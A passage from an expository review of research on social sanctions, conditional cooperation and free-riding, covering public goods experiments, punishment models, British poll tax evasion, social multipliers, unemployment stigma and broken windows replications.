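The evidence that people punish differently because their moral judgement has changed is less direct. Li and colleagues did not measure participants' moral opinions, and they note that their experiment cannot identify the psychological mechanism. None of these punishment experiments measured guilt, which should also be weaker where free-riding is common if moral judgement explains the change in punishment.

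### Littering in front of commuters

People may be less willing to punish strangers in the street than in an online game. In Berger and Hevenstone (2016), *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, two researchers went to busy transit stops in Bern, Zurich and New York. After a tram or train let off its passengers, one researcher threw an empty bottle near a bin while the other watched how people reacted. Beforehand, they sometimes put bags of trash around the bin and sometimes cleaned the area.

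Fradera (2016), in *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, reports that a bystander confronted the litterer in nearly 8% of cases when the surroundings were clean and in less than 3% when they were dirty. Bystanders picked up the discarded bottle in 16% of cases in clean surroundings, but in little more than 1% in dirty ones. Confrontation was more common in Bern (10%) than in New York (4%), but people in both cities shook their heads or muttered more often than they confronted the litterer.

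This is the most realistic evidence that informal sanctions weaken where violations are common, but the dirt may have affected more than bystanders' beliefs about what others do. A bottle spoils a clean platform more than a dirty one, so bystanders on the dirty platform may have reacted less because the harm was smaller. The smaller harm probably explains much of the difference in tidying up, since removing one bottle from a heap of rubbish achieves little. It is a less obvious reason not to confront someone, because throwing a bottle next to a bin is equally rude on either platform.

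The external penalty was also small even in clean surroundings, where fewer than one in ten litterers were confronted. If most commuters still use the bin, guilt, habit or the thought of a disapproving look must be much of the reason.

### How conditional punishers affect cooperation

Li and colleagues used a simple model to study what norm-enforcing and conformist punishment do to cooperation over time. In each period, agents meet in random pairs and base their decisions on what a sample of others did in the previous period. An agent cooperates if more than half of the sample were willing to punish defectors. Each agent also has one of four fixed rules for punishing a partner who defects:

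- Independent punishers always punish.
- Norm enforcers punish if more than half of their sample cooperated.
- Conformist punishers punish if more than half of their sample were willing to punish.
- The rest never punish.

Agents occasionally make mistakes and act at random. If mistakes are very rare and everyone observes the whole population, cooperation prevails in the long run when

independent punishers + ½ × (norm enforcers + conformist punishers) > ½

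where each term is a share of the population. Suppose 30% are independent punishers, 50% are conditional punishers of either kind and 20% never punish. When everyone cooperates, 80% are willing to punish, so 30% of the population would have to stop by mistake before the figure fell to one half. When everyone defects, only the 30% punish, and mistakes by another 20% are enough to raise the figure to one half. Cooperation is then harder to lose than to regain. With 30% conditional punishers instead of 50%, mistakes by only 10% could end cooperation, while restoring it would still take 20%, so defection would prevail.

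The formula treats the two kinds of conditional punisher alike, but their roles differ in the shorter run. Li and colleagues simulated 100 agents who each observed a sample of ten and made mistakes 5% of the time. Independent punishers were 30% of the population, too few to support cooperation alone.

Conformist punishers helped cooperation to start. When 30% of a population punish, about one in twenty random samples of ten contains a majority of punishers. A conformist who sees such a sample begins to punish, which makes similar samples more likely for others. A norm enforcer needs to see a majority of cooperators, which happens in about one in 50,000 samples if 7% of the population cooperate.

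Norm enforcers were better than conformists at sustaining cooperation. Once nearly everyone cooperates, a norm enforcer almost never sees a sample that would justify leniency. Conformists sometimes underestimate how many others punish, and when several stop punishing at once, cooperation can collapse. In the simulations, populations with only conformists as conditional punishers kept switching between high and low cooperation, while populations with both kinds reached high cooperation quickly and stayed there.

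In this model, norm enforcers make the sanction weaken as free-riding spreads. As in Traxler and Spichtig's model, they lock the population into either cooperation or defection. Agents who punish less as cooperation spreads make it easier to escape from defection. They cannot sustain high cooperation alone, but they can help when there are also norm enforcers.

The shares in the experiments would not quite satisfy the formula. About 19% of participants punished independently and 22% were norm enforcers, while 25% of participants in the other experiment were conformists. Even if no one were both a norm enforcer and a conformist, the left-hand side would be only about 0.43. But the formula assumes that people cooperate only if they expect a majority to punish. With the experiment's payoffs, a 30% chance of receiving 8 deduction points would reduce a defector's expected payoff by more than the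 7 points gained from defecting.

The model also keeps each agent's punishment rule fixed, so agents who lose by punishing never stop, and second-order free-riding cannot spread. The simulations show how the observed types would interact, but not whether those types would last.

### How steep the decline is

These studies measure different things, but each gives an idea of how much of the penalty remains when free-riding is common. The following figures compare it with the penalty when free-riding is rare:

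| Penalty | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| Willingness to sanction drunk driving, hazardous waste or speeding | 89–104% |
| Willingness to sanction newspaper theft, false sick days, licence-fee evasion or fare dodging | 77–81% |
| Willingness to sanction hiring without paying tax | 36% |
| Deduction points from all participants in Li and colleagues' experiment | About 70% |
| Deduction points from norm enforcers alone | 25% |
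| Direct confrontation of litterers | Under 40% |

The decline is small or absent for offences that can seriously harm others, moderate for most petty ones and steep for undeclared work. No penalty in the table falls to zero. Respondents who called an offence "very frequent" may not have thought that everybody committed it, so the survey cannot show what happens when everybody does. Li and colleagues studied a case close to that, in which more than 95% of the reference group had defected, and even norm enforcers still punished.

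Most of these figures describe how one person reacts, but the total penalty also depends on how many people are willing to react. Among Cheung's subjects, 67% of those who contributed all 6 points punished someone at least once, compared with 25% of those who contributed nothing. If people who stop contributing behave like the second group, universal free-riding would leave about 38% as many punishers. Multiplying this by the 70% in the table leaves about 26% of the penalty. This is only a rough guess, because someone who stops contributing when others do may still be more willing to punish than someone who never contributed.

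The share that remains makes a large difference in the running example. In the following table, the penalty starts at 4 and falls in a straight line to the stated share of that level when everyone free-rides:

| Penalty that remains when everyone free-rides | Free-riders at a cost of 1 | Free-riders at a cost of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 18% |
| 70% | 7% | 20% |
| 36% | 7% | 24% |
| 26% | 7% | 26% or 97% |
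| 0% | 7% or 100% | 100% |

If 70% of the penalty remains, free-riding hardly rises above its level under a constant penalty, and there is no tipping point at either cost. The same is true if 36% remains, except that feedback adds six percentage points of free-riding at the higher cost. If 26% remains, there is a tipping point at the higher cost, but cooperation collapses only if free-riding passes 89%. Traxler and Spichtig's result that universal free-riding is always an equilibrium holds only if the penalty vanishes completely, and no study here has found that it does.

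## Whether people match others' contributions because of sanctions

Even if people punish free-riders less where free-riding is common, they may match what others contribute for some other reason. People also match contributions in anonymous one-shot games, where nobody can punish anybody, and this is the hardest fact to explain by sanctions. The Zurich students who filled in contribution tables played such a game, and later samples behave similarly. Kölle and Quercia (2021), in *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, had 64 students in Cologne fill in such tables and classified 72% of them as conditional cooperators. Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose, and Polarized Norms*, classified 84% of about 1,200 Americans that way in a two-player online game.

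These people faced no fine, rebuke or exclusion, so external sanctions cannot be the immediate cause of their choices. Defenders of the sanction account can reply that people can feel guilty about free-riding even when unobserved. They can also argue that people match contributions out of habit. Free-riding outside the laboratory is often seen and often has consequences, so people may learn to give roughly what others give and then do the same in an experiment where nobody is watching.

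Both replies are reasonable, but they make the account harder to test. Experimenters rarely measure guilt, and habit can explain almost any behaviour that would have made sense in another setting. Guilt should depend on a belief that one ought to match others and disappear when there is nobody to wrong, whereas a habit could persist even when the other players are machines.

### What punishment adds

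External sanctions have a large effect on how much people contribute. In *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) had 210 people play in fixed groups of three for ten rounds. In some groups, players could punish each other after each round under Fehr and Gächter's (2002) rules. Each player could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others, and each point cost the punisher 1 and took 3 from the target.

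In the basic version, every player had 20 points and each point contributed returned 0.5 to everyone. In the other versions, one member had a larger endowment or a higher return. Average contributions over the ten rounds were as follows:

| Group | Player | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members equal | All | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| One member has 40 points but may give only 20 | Richer member | 9.4 | 15.3 |
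| | Others | 6.8 | 15.7 |
| One member has 40 points and may give them all | Richer member | 9.1 | 28.3 |
| | Others | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| One member gets 0.75 per point contributed | Favoured member | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| | Others | 8.6 | 12.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over time in every kind of group. In equal groups they averaged 2.2 points in the last five rounds, compared with 16.9 when players could punish. Punishment also kept contributions high in Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiments.

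Reuben and Riedl also asked 225 students who took no part in the game what contributions would be fair. For equal groups, 59% said that everyone should give everything. When the question stated that one member gave less than the maximum, 74% of answers were that the other two should give equal amounts. Yet this shared view did not keep contributions up without punishment.

Punishers seem to have enforced the same standard. Reuben and Riedl found that the rule that best fitted the punishments in equal groups that had not reached full contribution was almost exactly that everyone should give the same amount. They estimated that each point a player held back in those groups brought punishment worth roughly 0.7 to 1 point, while the player gained only 0.5 by keeping it. Where the richer member could give all 40 points, punishers expected that member to give about twice as much as the others.

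These results do not show that people match others because they fear punishment. Matching is a response to others' contributions, and a group of perfect matchers can settle at 2 points as easily as at 17. Punishment affects which level the group reaches and, in unequal groups, what counts as a fair match. The decline in contributions without punishment is also consistent with people feeling less guilt as others give less, though it is evidence against guilt being strong enough to sustain contributions alone.

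### When a penalty and a norm work together

People can also infer from a penalty that others regard an action as wrong. In *Deviant or Wrong?*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2018) tested whether this inference makes small penalties more effective. They used a trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return.

The 418 participants played ten rounds with changing partners. Investors could send 0, 4 or 8 units, which were tripled, and could ask the trustee to return half of the tripled amount. In some sessions, a trustee who ignored the request lost 5 units. Since half of the tripled amount was 6 or 12 units, trustees still earned more by keeping everything than by complying. Some participants also read that most people in an earlier survey had thought trustees should return at least half (an injunctive norm), or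 that most trustees had done so (a descriptive norm).

The table shows the average share of the tripled money that trustees returned after a request:

| Information | Half is 6 units, no penalty | Half is 6 units, penalty | Half is 12 units, no penalty | Half is 12 units, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 34% | 37% | 37% |
| Most thought it right to return half | 24% | 43% | 31% | 32% |
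| Most returned half | 23% | 32% | 31% | 22% |

Neither the penalty nor the information clearly raised returns by itself. The penalty and the injunctive message together did so when the request was for 6 units. Complying then left a trustee only 1 unit worse off than returning nothing, so even a weak sense of obligation could make up the difference. When the request was for 12 units, complying left a trustee 7 units worse off, and the combination had no clear effect.

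Among trustees facing a penalty and a request for 12 units, news that most people comply lowered returns from 37% to 22% (last row). In a model with a declining sanction, this news should increase compliance, because a violation feels worse when most others comply. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that trustees exploited the message's vagueness, for example by telling themselves that others had complied only when it cost little, but they did not measure these beliefs. The result may not carry over to a public good, because a trustee repays one particular person, but it shows that a descriptive norm does not always strengthen a penalty.

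### Whether people think they ought to match

If guilt explains matching, people should think matching is right. Kölle and Quercia measured this separately from behaviour by describing the public goods game to 179 other students, who rated how socially appropriate each contribution was. A student earned €10 if one randomly chosen rating agreed with the most common answer, which gave raters a reason to report the shared view instead of their own.

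The game had four players with 20 tokens each, and each token given returned 0.5 to everyone. The ratings below run from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The last column expresses the gap between matching and free-riding as a percentage of its largest value:

| Others' average contribution | Rating of matching it | Rating of giving nothing | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 100% |
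| 15 | 0.89 | −0.88 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.83 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.86 | −0.66 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0% |

The Cologne raters gave matching the highest rating whenever the others' contributions were known. They rated giving all 20 tokens when the others gave nothing at −0.54, and only a fifth of them found it at all appropriate. This contradicts the study that Fehr and Schurtenberger review, in which people considered full contribution the most appropriate choice whatever others gave. The Cologne raters considered full contribution most appropriate only when the others' contributions were unknown.

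The ratings also show that disapproval of a complete free-rider hardly changes until others give very little, and then vanishes. If disapproval is a fair guide to the penalty, this suggests an unusual shape for the sanction function. Suppose that an average contribution of 5 out of 20 corresponds to 75% free-riding, and that the penalty in the running example with a cost of 1 falls in the same way as disapproval. With 75% free-riding, 92% of people would still be willing to contribute, compared with 50% when the penalty falls in a straight line. Cooperation would be harder to destroy, but there would still be no penalty for free-riding if everyone did it.

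When the others gave 20 tokens, giving 19 instead of 20 lowered the rating from 0.91 to 0.29, while giving 18 lowered it only a little further, to 0.19. In Fehr and Schurtenberger's formula, by contrast, discomfort grows with the square of the shortfall, so being one token short would cause almost none. The raters' strictness about small shortfalls is hard to reconcile with the many conditional cooperators who give slightly less than others do.

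The ratings predicted choices well when people knew what others gave. Kölle and Quercia's estimates imply that moving up one point on the rating scale was worth about 6.7 monetary units to the average participant. If the others gave everything, matching them was rated 1.82 points higher than free-riding. That gap was worth about 12 units, slightly more than the 10 a person gained by free-riding.

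When people did not know what others would give, the appropriateness ratings did not predict how much they gave. Raters judged full contribution most appropriate, but participants gave 9.6 tokens on average, close to the 10.3 that the raters expected them to give. Kölle and Quercia conclude that people follow a norm only if they expect others to do so.

This is direct evidence that an injunctive norm of matching exists, which earlier experiments had only implied. It is weaker evidence that the norm makes people match, because someone who dislikes unequal earnings would also match others' contributions and might well call matching appropriate. Ratings of appropriateness also don't measure guilt.

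### Partners who are hard to predict

A person may respond to more than the average of others' contributions. Dimant and colleagues gave paired players 4 tokens each, and each token contributed returned 0.7 to each player. Before choosing, participants saw the distribution from which their partner's contribution would be drawn. Its average was either 1.6 or 2.4 tokens, and the contributions were tightly clustered, loosely spread or polarized, meaning that most partners gave nearly nothing or nearly everything.

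Raising the partner's average contribution by 0.8 tokens led participants to contribute about 0.7 tokens more, and it raised the amount they personally thought people ought to give by 0.4 tokens. A descriptive norm can therefore change a person's idea of what is right, even when no one threatens a sanction.

Participants' responses also varied widely when their partners' contributions did, and a polarized distribution led people to give either a lot or very little. This would not happen if the discomfort of giving more or less than others grew with the square of the difference, because each person would then respond only to the average contribution.

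Inequity aversion of the kind that Fehr and Schmidt describe can produce such a split. Giving one more token costs 0.3. It reduces the discomfort of being ahead (β) if the partner gives more, and adds to the discomfort of being behind (α) if the partner gives less. A person therefore keeps adding tokens as long as the chance that the partner gives no more than they already do is below

(β − 0.3)/(α + β)

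If α and β are both 0.8, this limit is 31%. A person with this limit gives close to what most partners give when the partners' contributions are tightly clustered. When more than 31% of partners give nothing, the person also gives nothing, while someone with a higher limit might give everything.

But inequity aversion alone predicts lower contributions than participants made. If people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, the limit is always below 35%, so they should give no more than the typical partner. When partners' contributions were tightly clustered around an average of 1.6 or 2.4 tokens, participants gave roughly 2.0 or 2.7, respectively. Their own values may help explain this, since before seeing any distribution they said on average that one should give 2.9 tokens. Dimant and colleagues found that these personal values influenced contributions more when partners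 were hard to predict.

### People who match computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divided into the same types when they played with computers as when they played with humans. About half were conditional cooperators, even when nobody else benefited from what they gave. Guilt towards others, reciprocity and inequity aversion give people no reason to match a computer's contributions. People who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more.

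People can match others' contributions out of confusion if they think of the project as a joint venture that pays off only when everyone puts money in. The word "invest" in the original instructions may have encouraged this. A table with a separate space for each possible contribution also suggests that the answers should differ.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues tested understanding by asking whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what others contribute. It does not, because free-riding is a dominant strategy. They found that standard control questions do not guarantee that people understand this.

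Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the comparison with a stricter quiz, which participants had to answer correctly before continuing. The mix of types now differed between games with humans and games with computers, and people contributed more when playing with humans. By Wang and colleagues' measure, no more than 4% of participants misunderstood the game. The researchers suggest that social norms may explain why people still gave when playing with computers.

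The low figure depends on which question participants are asked. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), a reply to Wang and colleagues, mainly objects that 74% of participants in one of the two experiments still answered the 2016 question incorrectly. After the quiz, Wang and colleagues had measured understanding with a different question, which asked how much to contribute to earn the most when the others had given 30 units. A person can answer zero to that question and still believe that, in general, contributing encourages others to contribute in the same round.

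Strømland and colleagues also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% misunderstood the game and the mix of types depended substantially on understanding. Only 72 people in Wang and colleagues' experiment provided data on whether misunderstanding was related to type, too few to rule out a connection. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that no group received the older, shorter instructions, so the experiment cannot show that the quiz reduced confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues answer in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

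The difference Wang and colleagues found between human and computer partners is good evidence that some cooperation depends on having human partners. It does not show that confusion is unimportant, although their title implies that it is.

In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested more directly whether people match others' contributions mostly in a failed attempt to earn more. They told some participants which choices maximized their own income and which maximized the group's. If matching were mostly such a mistake, this information should have reduced it, but it had no statistically significant effect on participants' contribution tables or on what they gave in repeated play.

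But explanations do not always improve understanding. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an online experiment in which 43% of people who read short instructions understood both what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. Longer instructions with worked examples lowered the figure to 32%, and an interactive tool raised it only to 51%.

Playing against a computer may also be a poor test of how people behave without a partner. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people who moved first in a prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much like a human, but defected 16% more often against a roulette wheel. They may have expected the computer to learn from their choices. This supports the habit reply, since people who treat a machine as a partner may be applying rules they learned with other people.

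Confusion might also explain part of the decline in contributions over repeated rounds, because confused players can learn from their own earnings that giving loses money. Most experiments show players both others' decisions and their own payoffs, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two. They concluded from the behaviour of 616 people in Switzerland that learning explained the decline better than disappointment with others. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, drew a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

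*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) concludes instead, from an experiment in which players had limited information, that simple learning could not reproduce the pattern economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators. In any case, learning cannot produce the slope of a table that people fill in once, before seeing any results.

### How much each cause accounts for

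The best attempt to divide conditional cooperation among its causes comes from Prague. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, analysed the choices of 191 students in groups of four. Each player had 10 tokens, and each token given returned 0.75 to everyone. The students filled in four contribution tables, in varying order. In all four, the other group members were real people who kept their earnings, but the source of their contributions changed:

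| Source of the others' contributions | Number the student responded to | Extra tokens given per extra token | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own choices | Their average contribution | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Choices by three people outside the group | Their average contribution | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Random draws by a computer | Their average contribution | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Random draws by a computer | Average of three unrelated random numbers | 0.322 | 40.8% |

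Each step down the table removes a possible reason for matching. Contributions chosen by outsiders do not show that one's own group members are kind, so reciprocity should not lead people to match them. Random contributions give people no human example to follow, which leaves inequity aversion as a possible reason to match. An unrelated random number carries no information about anyone's earnings, so inequity aversion should not make people respond to it. Students who still gave more when that number was higher may have been confused, or the irrelevant number may have influenced them, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

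Katuščák and Miklánek worried that students who saw four similar tables might overlook the differences, so they ran another experiment in which each person filled in only the first or the last type of table. The share they could not attribute to any social motive fell from 65% to 59%, and to 45% among those who understood the instructions well.

The second column of figures below starts from that 45% and assumes that the social motives keep the same relative sizes as in the main experiment:

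| Cause | Main experiment | People who understood well |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, including guilt at disappointing group members | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Conformity, including following a norm | 11% | 17% |
| Inequity aversion | 24% | 38% |
| Confusion, anchoring and other causes | 65% | 45% |

These shares are rough, because the evidence for conformity was weak and the method assumes that the causes add up. Someone who follows an irrelevant number when they have no better information may still match real contributions out of fairness, but the method attributes part of that matching to confusion, so the last row is probably too high. The return of 0.75 also made contributing unusually cheap, and inequity aversion might account for less where giving is more expensive.

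Earlier estimates differ. Katuščák and Miklánek report that Bardsley and Sausgruber estimated that reciprocity accounted for two thirds of the combined effect of reciprocity and conformity, but did not separate out inequity aversion or confusion. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner found that anchoring and inequity aversion were about equally important and that reciprocity had a small role.

The Prague experiment had no external sanctions, so they explain none of the matching there. Guilt at disappointing group members explains almost none of it. If the guilt instead comes from breaking a norm of doing what others do, it counts as conformity and explains at most 11% to 17% of the matching.

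Guilt could explain more if people also think they ought to match contributions that a computer chose for others. It would then belong in the inequity aversion row as well, and its upper limit would rise to 35% in the main experiment and 55% among people who understood well. Kölle and Quercia's raters judged only contributions that people had chosen, so their ratings do not show which limit applies. People might also follow an irrelevant number out of a habit they learned under real sanctions, and that habit would then belong in the last row with confusion and anchoring.

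## Whether free-riding spreads and tips outside the laboratory

Laboratory games can show why one person matches another, but Traxler and Spichtig's model also makes predictions about whole populations over many years. If the penalty for free-riding weakens as free-riding spreads, a shock to compliance should grow as people respond to one another. Similar places should sometimes settle at different levels of compliance, and lost compliance should be slow to return. Field data support slow recovery and some amplification reasonably well, but offer little evidence that similar places settle permanently at different levels.

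### Whether lost compliance is slow to return

The clearest evidence comes from British local taxes. In 1990, Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax with a poll tax, which charged nearly every adult in an area the same amount regardless of income. Many people thought this unfair, and protesters campaigned under the slogan "Don't Register, Don't Pay, Don't Collect". In 1993, the government replaced the poll tax with another tax based on property values.

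Besley, Jensen and Persson, in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, followed 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. They measured evasion as the share of the tax due that a council failed to collect:

| Period | Average evasion |
|---|---|
| 1980–89, old property tax | 2.8% |
| 1990–92, poll tax | 10–15% |
| 1993–94, new property-based tax | 6.3% |
| 2009 | 2.7% |

Evasion took about ten years to drop back after the poll tax ended, according to VoxEU's *Norms of tax compliance*, a column on the same research. It should have dropped back immediately if people had objected only to the tax itself. Besley and colleagues split the councils in half by how much evasion had risen under the poll tax, after allowing for income, housing and politics. Both halves had the same levels and trends of evasion in the 1980s, but after 1993 evasion stayed measurably higher until 2002 in the half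 where it had risen more. The episode cost councils between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, and roughly half of that loss came after the poll tax had ended.

The main threat to this inference is that something other than a norm may have kept evasion high in the same places. Besley and colleagues checked several other explanations. Tax bills per dwelling followed the same path in both halves, as did the number of court summonses per payment reminder. Evasion of local business taxes did not differ, so the councils with more evasion were not just worse at collecting money. Local politics was a more serious worry, because evasion of the poll tax was about four percentage points higher where the Labour Party controlled the council. An earlier version of the paper, by Persson, Besley and Jensen, reported that one party narrowly winning a majority led to more vigorous tax enforcement.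 But allowing for Labour control hardly changed the later pattern.

Learning from experience is harder to rule out. Someone who ignored the poll tax and got away with it may have concluded that councils rarely pursue small debts. The VoxEU column calls it implausible that people still expected lax enforcement under the new tax, but the figures on summonses only record what councils did, so they don't establish what residents expected. A habit of not paying would also fade slowly, even if nobody's reputation were at stake. The poll tax is therefore strong evidence that lost compliance returns slowly, but weaker evidence that a reduced social penalty was the reason.

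Besley and colleagues also derive that penalty from reputation, as Bénabou and Tirole do, but assume that neighbours discover only some evaders. This gives the penalty another reason to fall as evasion spreads. If neighbours discover half of all evaders, someone with a clean record has about a 5% chance of being an evader when 10% of people evade, and a 25% chance when 40% do. A clean record is then worth less, so people lose less by risking it.

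### Whether shocks are amplified

Slow recovery and amplification depend on the same quantity, the feedback, which is how much free-riding one additional point of free-riding by others brings about. If the feedback is 0.5, one point leads to another half a point, then a quarter, and so on, until the total is two points. The total is called the social multiplier:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − feedback)

In the running example, the feedback in the cooperative state is 0.08 when contributing costs 1 and 0.59 when it costs 2, so the multipliers are 1.1 and 2.4. At a tipping point the feedback is above 1, so the multiplier formula no longer applies and a small shock keeps growing.

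In Britain, the excess of evasion over its old level fell from between 7 and 12 points under the poll tax to 3.5 points in the next two years. This implies that roughly 40% to 60% of the excess survived each year. Yet even at 60%, only about 0.05 points would have remained by 2002, when the two halves of the sample still differed clearly. Evasion apparently fell fast at first and then much more slowly, so a single feedback figure does not fit both phases.

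Galbiati and Zanella (2012) give a larger estimate in *The tax evasion social multiplier*, based on audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy. They estimated a multiplier of about 3, so a shock that at first raised average concealed income by €100 would end up raising it by about €300. In their model, the feedback comes entirely from overstretched enforcement, with no role for guilt or disapproval.

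Galbiati and Zanella's method compares how much evasion varies between individuals with how much it varies between groups. Suppose that concealed income has a standard deviation of €10,000 and that taxpayers decide independently. The averages of groups of 100 should then have a standard deviation of about €1,000. If taxpayers in each group influence one another with a multiplier of 3, it should be about €3,000. But group averages also vary more when everyone in a district faces the same bad harvest or the same lenient tax office. In *The Social Multiplier of Tax Evasion*, an earlier version of their paper, they write that comparing different subpopulations mitigates such problems, but only under restrictive assumptions. If those assumptions fail, part of the multiplier of 3 reflects shared conditions rather than social influence.

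An experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers decide who learns what. Frey and Meier's *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior* reports an experiment at the University of Zurich, where students decide anonymously each semester whether to give 7 francs to a loan fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The administration told 1,000 randomly chosen students that 64% of students had given to both funds, and another 1,000 that 46% had. Both figures were true, since the first was for a recent semester and the second was a ten-year average.

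In the first group 77.0% gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7% in the second. This difference could easily be due to chance. When Frey and Meier adjusted for how often each student had given before, it grew to 4.6 percentage points and became statistically significant. The adjustment is legitimate, but it doubles the estimate, which is a reason for a little caution. Students who had always or never given hardly reacted. Those who had sometimes given reacted most, as one would expect if they were close to their cooperation threshold.

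Frey and Meier also asked other students to guess how many gave. Judging by the correlation between guesses and giving, a rise from 46% to 64% in the expected share would increase giving by 11.5 points, more than twice the experimental effect. They attribute the difference to a false consensus effect, in which people who give assume that others do too. Converted into feedback, the estimates are as follows:

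| Evidence | Feedback | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, random information | 0.13–0.26 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Zurich, correlation with students' guesses | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| British councils, first two years after the poll tax | 0.4–0.6 | 1.7–2.5 |
| Italian audits | 0.67 | 3 |

The only row based on random assignment shows the smallest feedback. Part of the difference may be real, because overstretched auditors can amplify tax evasion but not a failure to donate. Still, the second row shows how easily a multiplier of 1.3 can appear to be nearly 3 when it is estimated from a correlation.

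The Zurich result also provides little evidence about sanctions, because nobody could see who had donated and so external penalties cannot explain it. Frey and Meier list three possible explanations: a social norm, reciprocity, and others' donations being a sign that the fund is worthwhile. They do not claim to distinguish between these.

### Whether breaking a work norm hurts less where many people break it

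All of these studies infer the penalty from behaviour, whereas research on unemployment examines it more directly. If working is a social norm, unemployed people should feel less shame where many others are also unemployed. Most of them want a job, so they are not free-riders in the usual sense, but they may still feel the stigma of not working.

Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, tested this with seven waves of a British household survey that measured psychological well-being on a twelve-question scale. Unemployed people reported better well-being when unemployment was higher in their region or household, or when their partner was also unemployed. The pattern was far stronger for men and held when Clark compared the same people over time. People whose well-being had fallen most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed. High unemployment could therefore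 sustain itself by making unemployment easier to bear and the search for work less urgent.

A later study, *Staying Down with the Joneses* (Howley and Knight, 2021), used neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people instead of regions, with 227,785 observations from England. In neighbourhoods where 4% of working-age people were involuntarily out of work, the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was 1.86 points on a 36-point scale, compared with 0.52 points where 56% were. The penalty was therefore nearly three quarters smaller, but hardly any neighbourhood has a rate near 56%. The study's estimates imply that an increase from 10% to 20% would shrink the gap only from about 1.7 to 1.5 points. The effect was clear for men and uncertain for women, and Howley and Knight do not claim that it is causal.

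Other data point the opposite way. Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, analysed answers from 130,264 people in 137 European regions between 2002 and 2017. They compared each region with itself over time and allowed for other reasons the effect of being unemployed might differ between regions, such as more generous benefits. The gap in life satisfaction between unemployed people and others widened when unemployment rose. The change in the happiness gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

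The most likely reason is that high unemployment also makes it harder to find another job, which could hide a fall in stigma. Some biases work the other way. Hajdu and Hajdu describe research suggesting that healthier and more skilled workers also lose their jobs in a recession, so the unemployed appear healthier as a group even if no individual feels better. They conclude that the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the work norm, and note that studies that measure the norm directly tend to find that a weaker norm makes unemployment easier to bear. Norms may also respond to decades of high unemployment rather than to a few bad years. That would reconcile the findings from English neighbourhoods with those from European regions, though nobody has shown this. The evidence that this penalty declines is mixed so far.

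### Whether seeing one norm broken weakens another

Free-riding could spread further if people who see one rule broken become more willing to break a different one. This is the idea behind the "broken windows" theory, which the criminologists James Q. Wilson and George Kelling proposed in 1982. They argued that people who see graffiti and litter conclude that nobody enforces the rules, and so become more likely to commit more serious offences.

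The best-known support comes from *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008), which reports six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, an envelope with a visible five-euro note stuck out of a mailbox, and about twice as many passers-by stole it when there was litter or graffiti nearby.

Replications have produced weaker evidence. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, reports an experiment in Seattle in which 2,786 people walked past a stamped letter containing a five-dollar bill. The share who stole it was 1.6% in clean surroundings and 1.8% in littered ones. There were only 47 thefts, but the results still narrowly rule out a doubling of the theft rate. Disorder did make people less helpful, reducing the share who posted the letter from 10.0% to 6.2%. The Groningen researchers could not have detected such a change because they counted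 people who posted the envelope together with people who left it alone.

Volker (2017) ran 84 experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found a smaller effect than the original experiments did. The 2014 paper *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* criticises both the design and the analysis of the early experiments. Lanfear mentions a successful replication near two German student dormitories, but reviews of the wider literature by researchers at Northeastern University (2019) concluded that disorder in a neighbourhood does not cause people to break the law or commit more crime. A large general effect of litter on theft now looks unlikely.

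How far violations of one norm spread to another may depend on how similar the two norms seem. In the laboratory part of *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024), participants saw someone either cheat or report honestly in a dice game. Seeing someone cheat raised rule-breaking by 20.6 percentage points in the same game and by 19.7 points in a different task that people considered fairly similar. In the least similar task, which involved virtual red traffic lights, the increase was only 6 points and could be due to chance. The increase became clear when participants had an opportunity to cheat at dice themselves before the traffic-light task.

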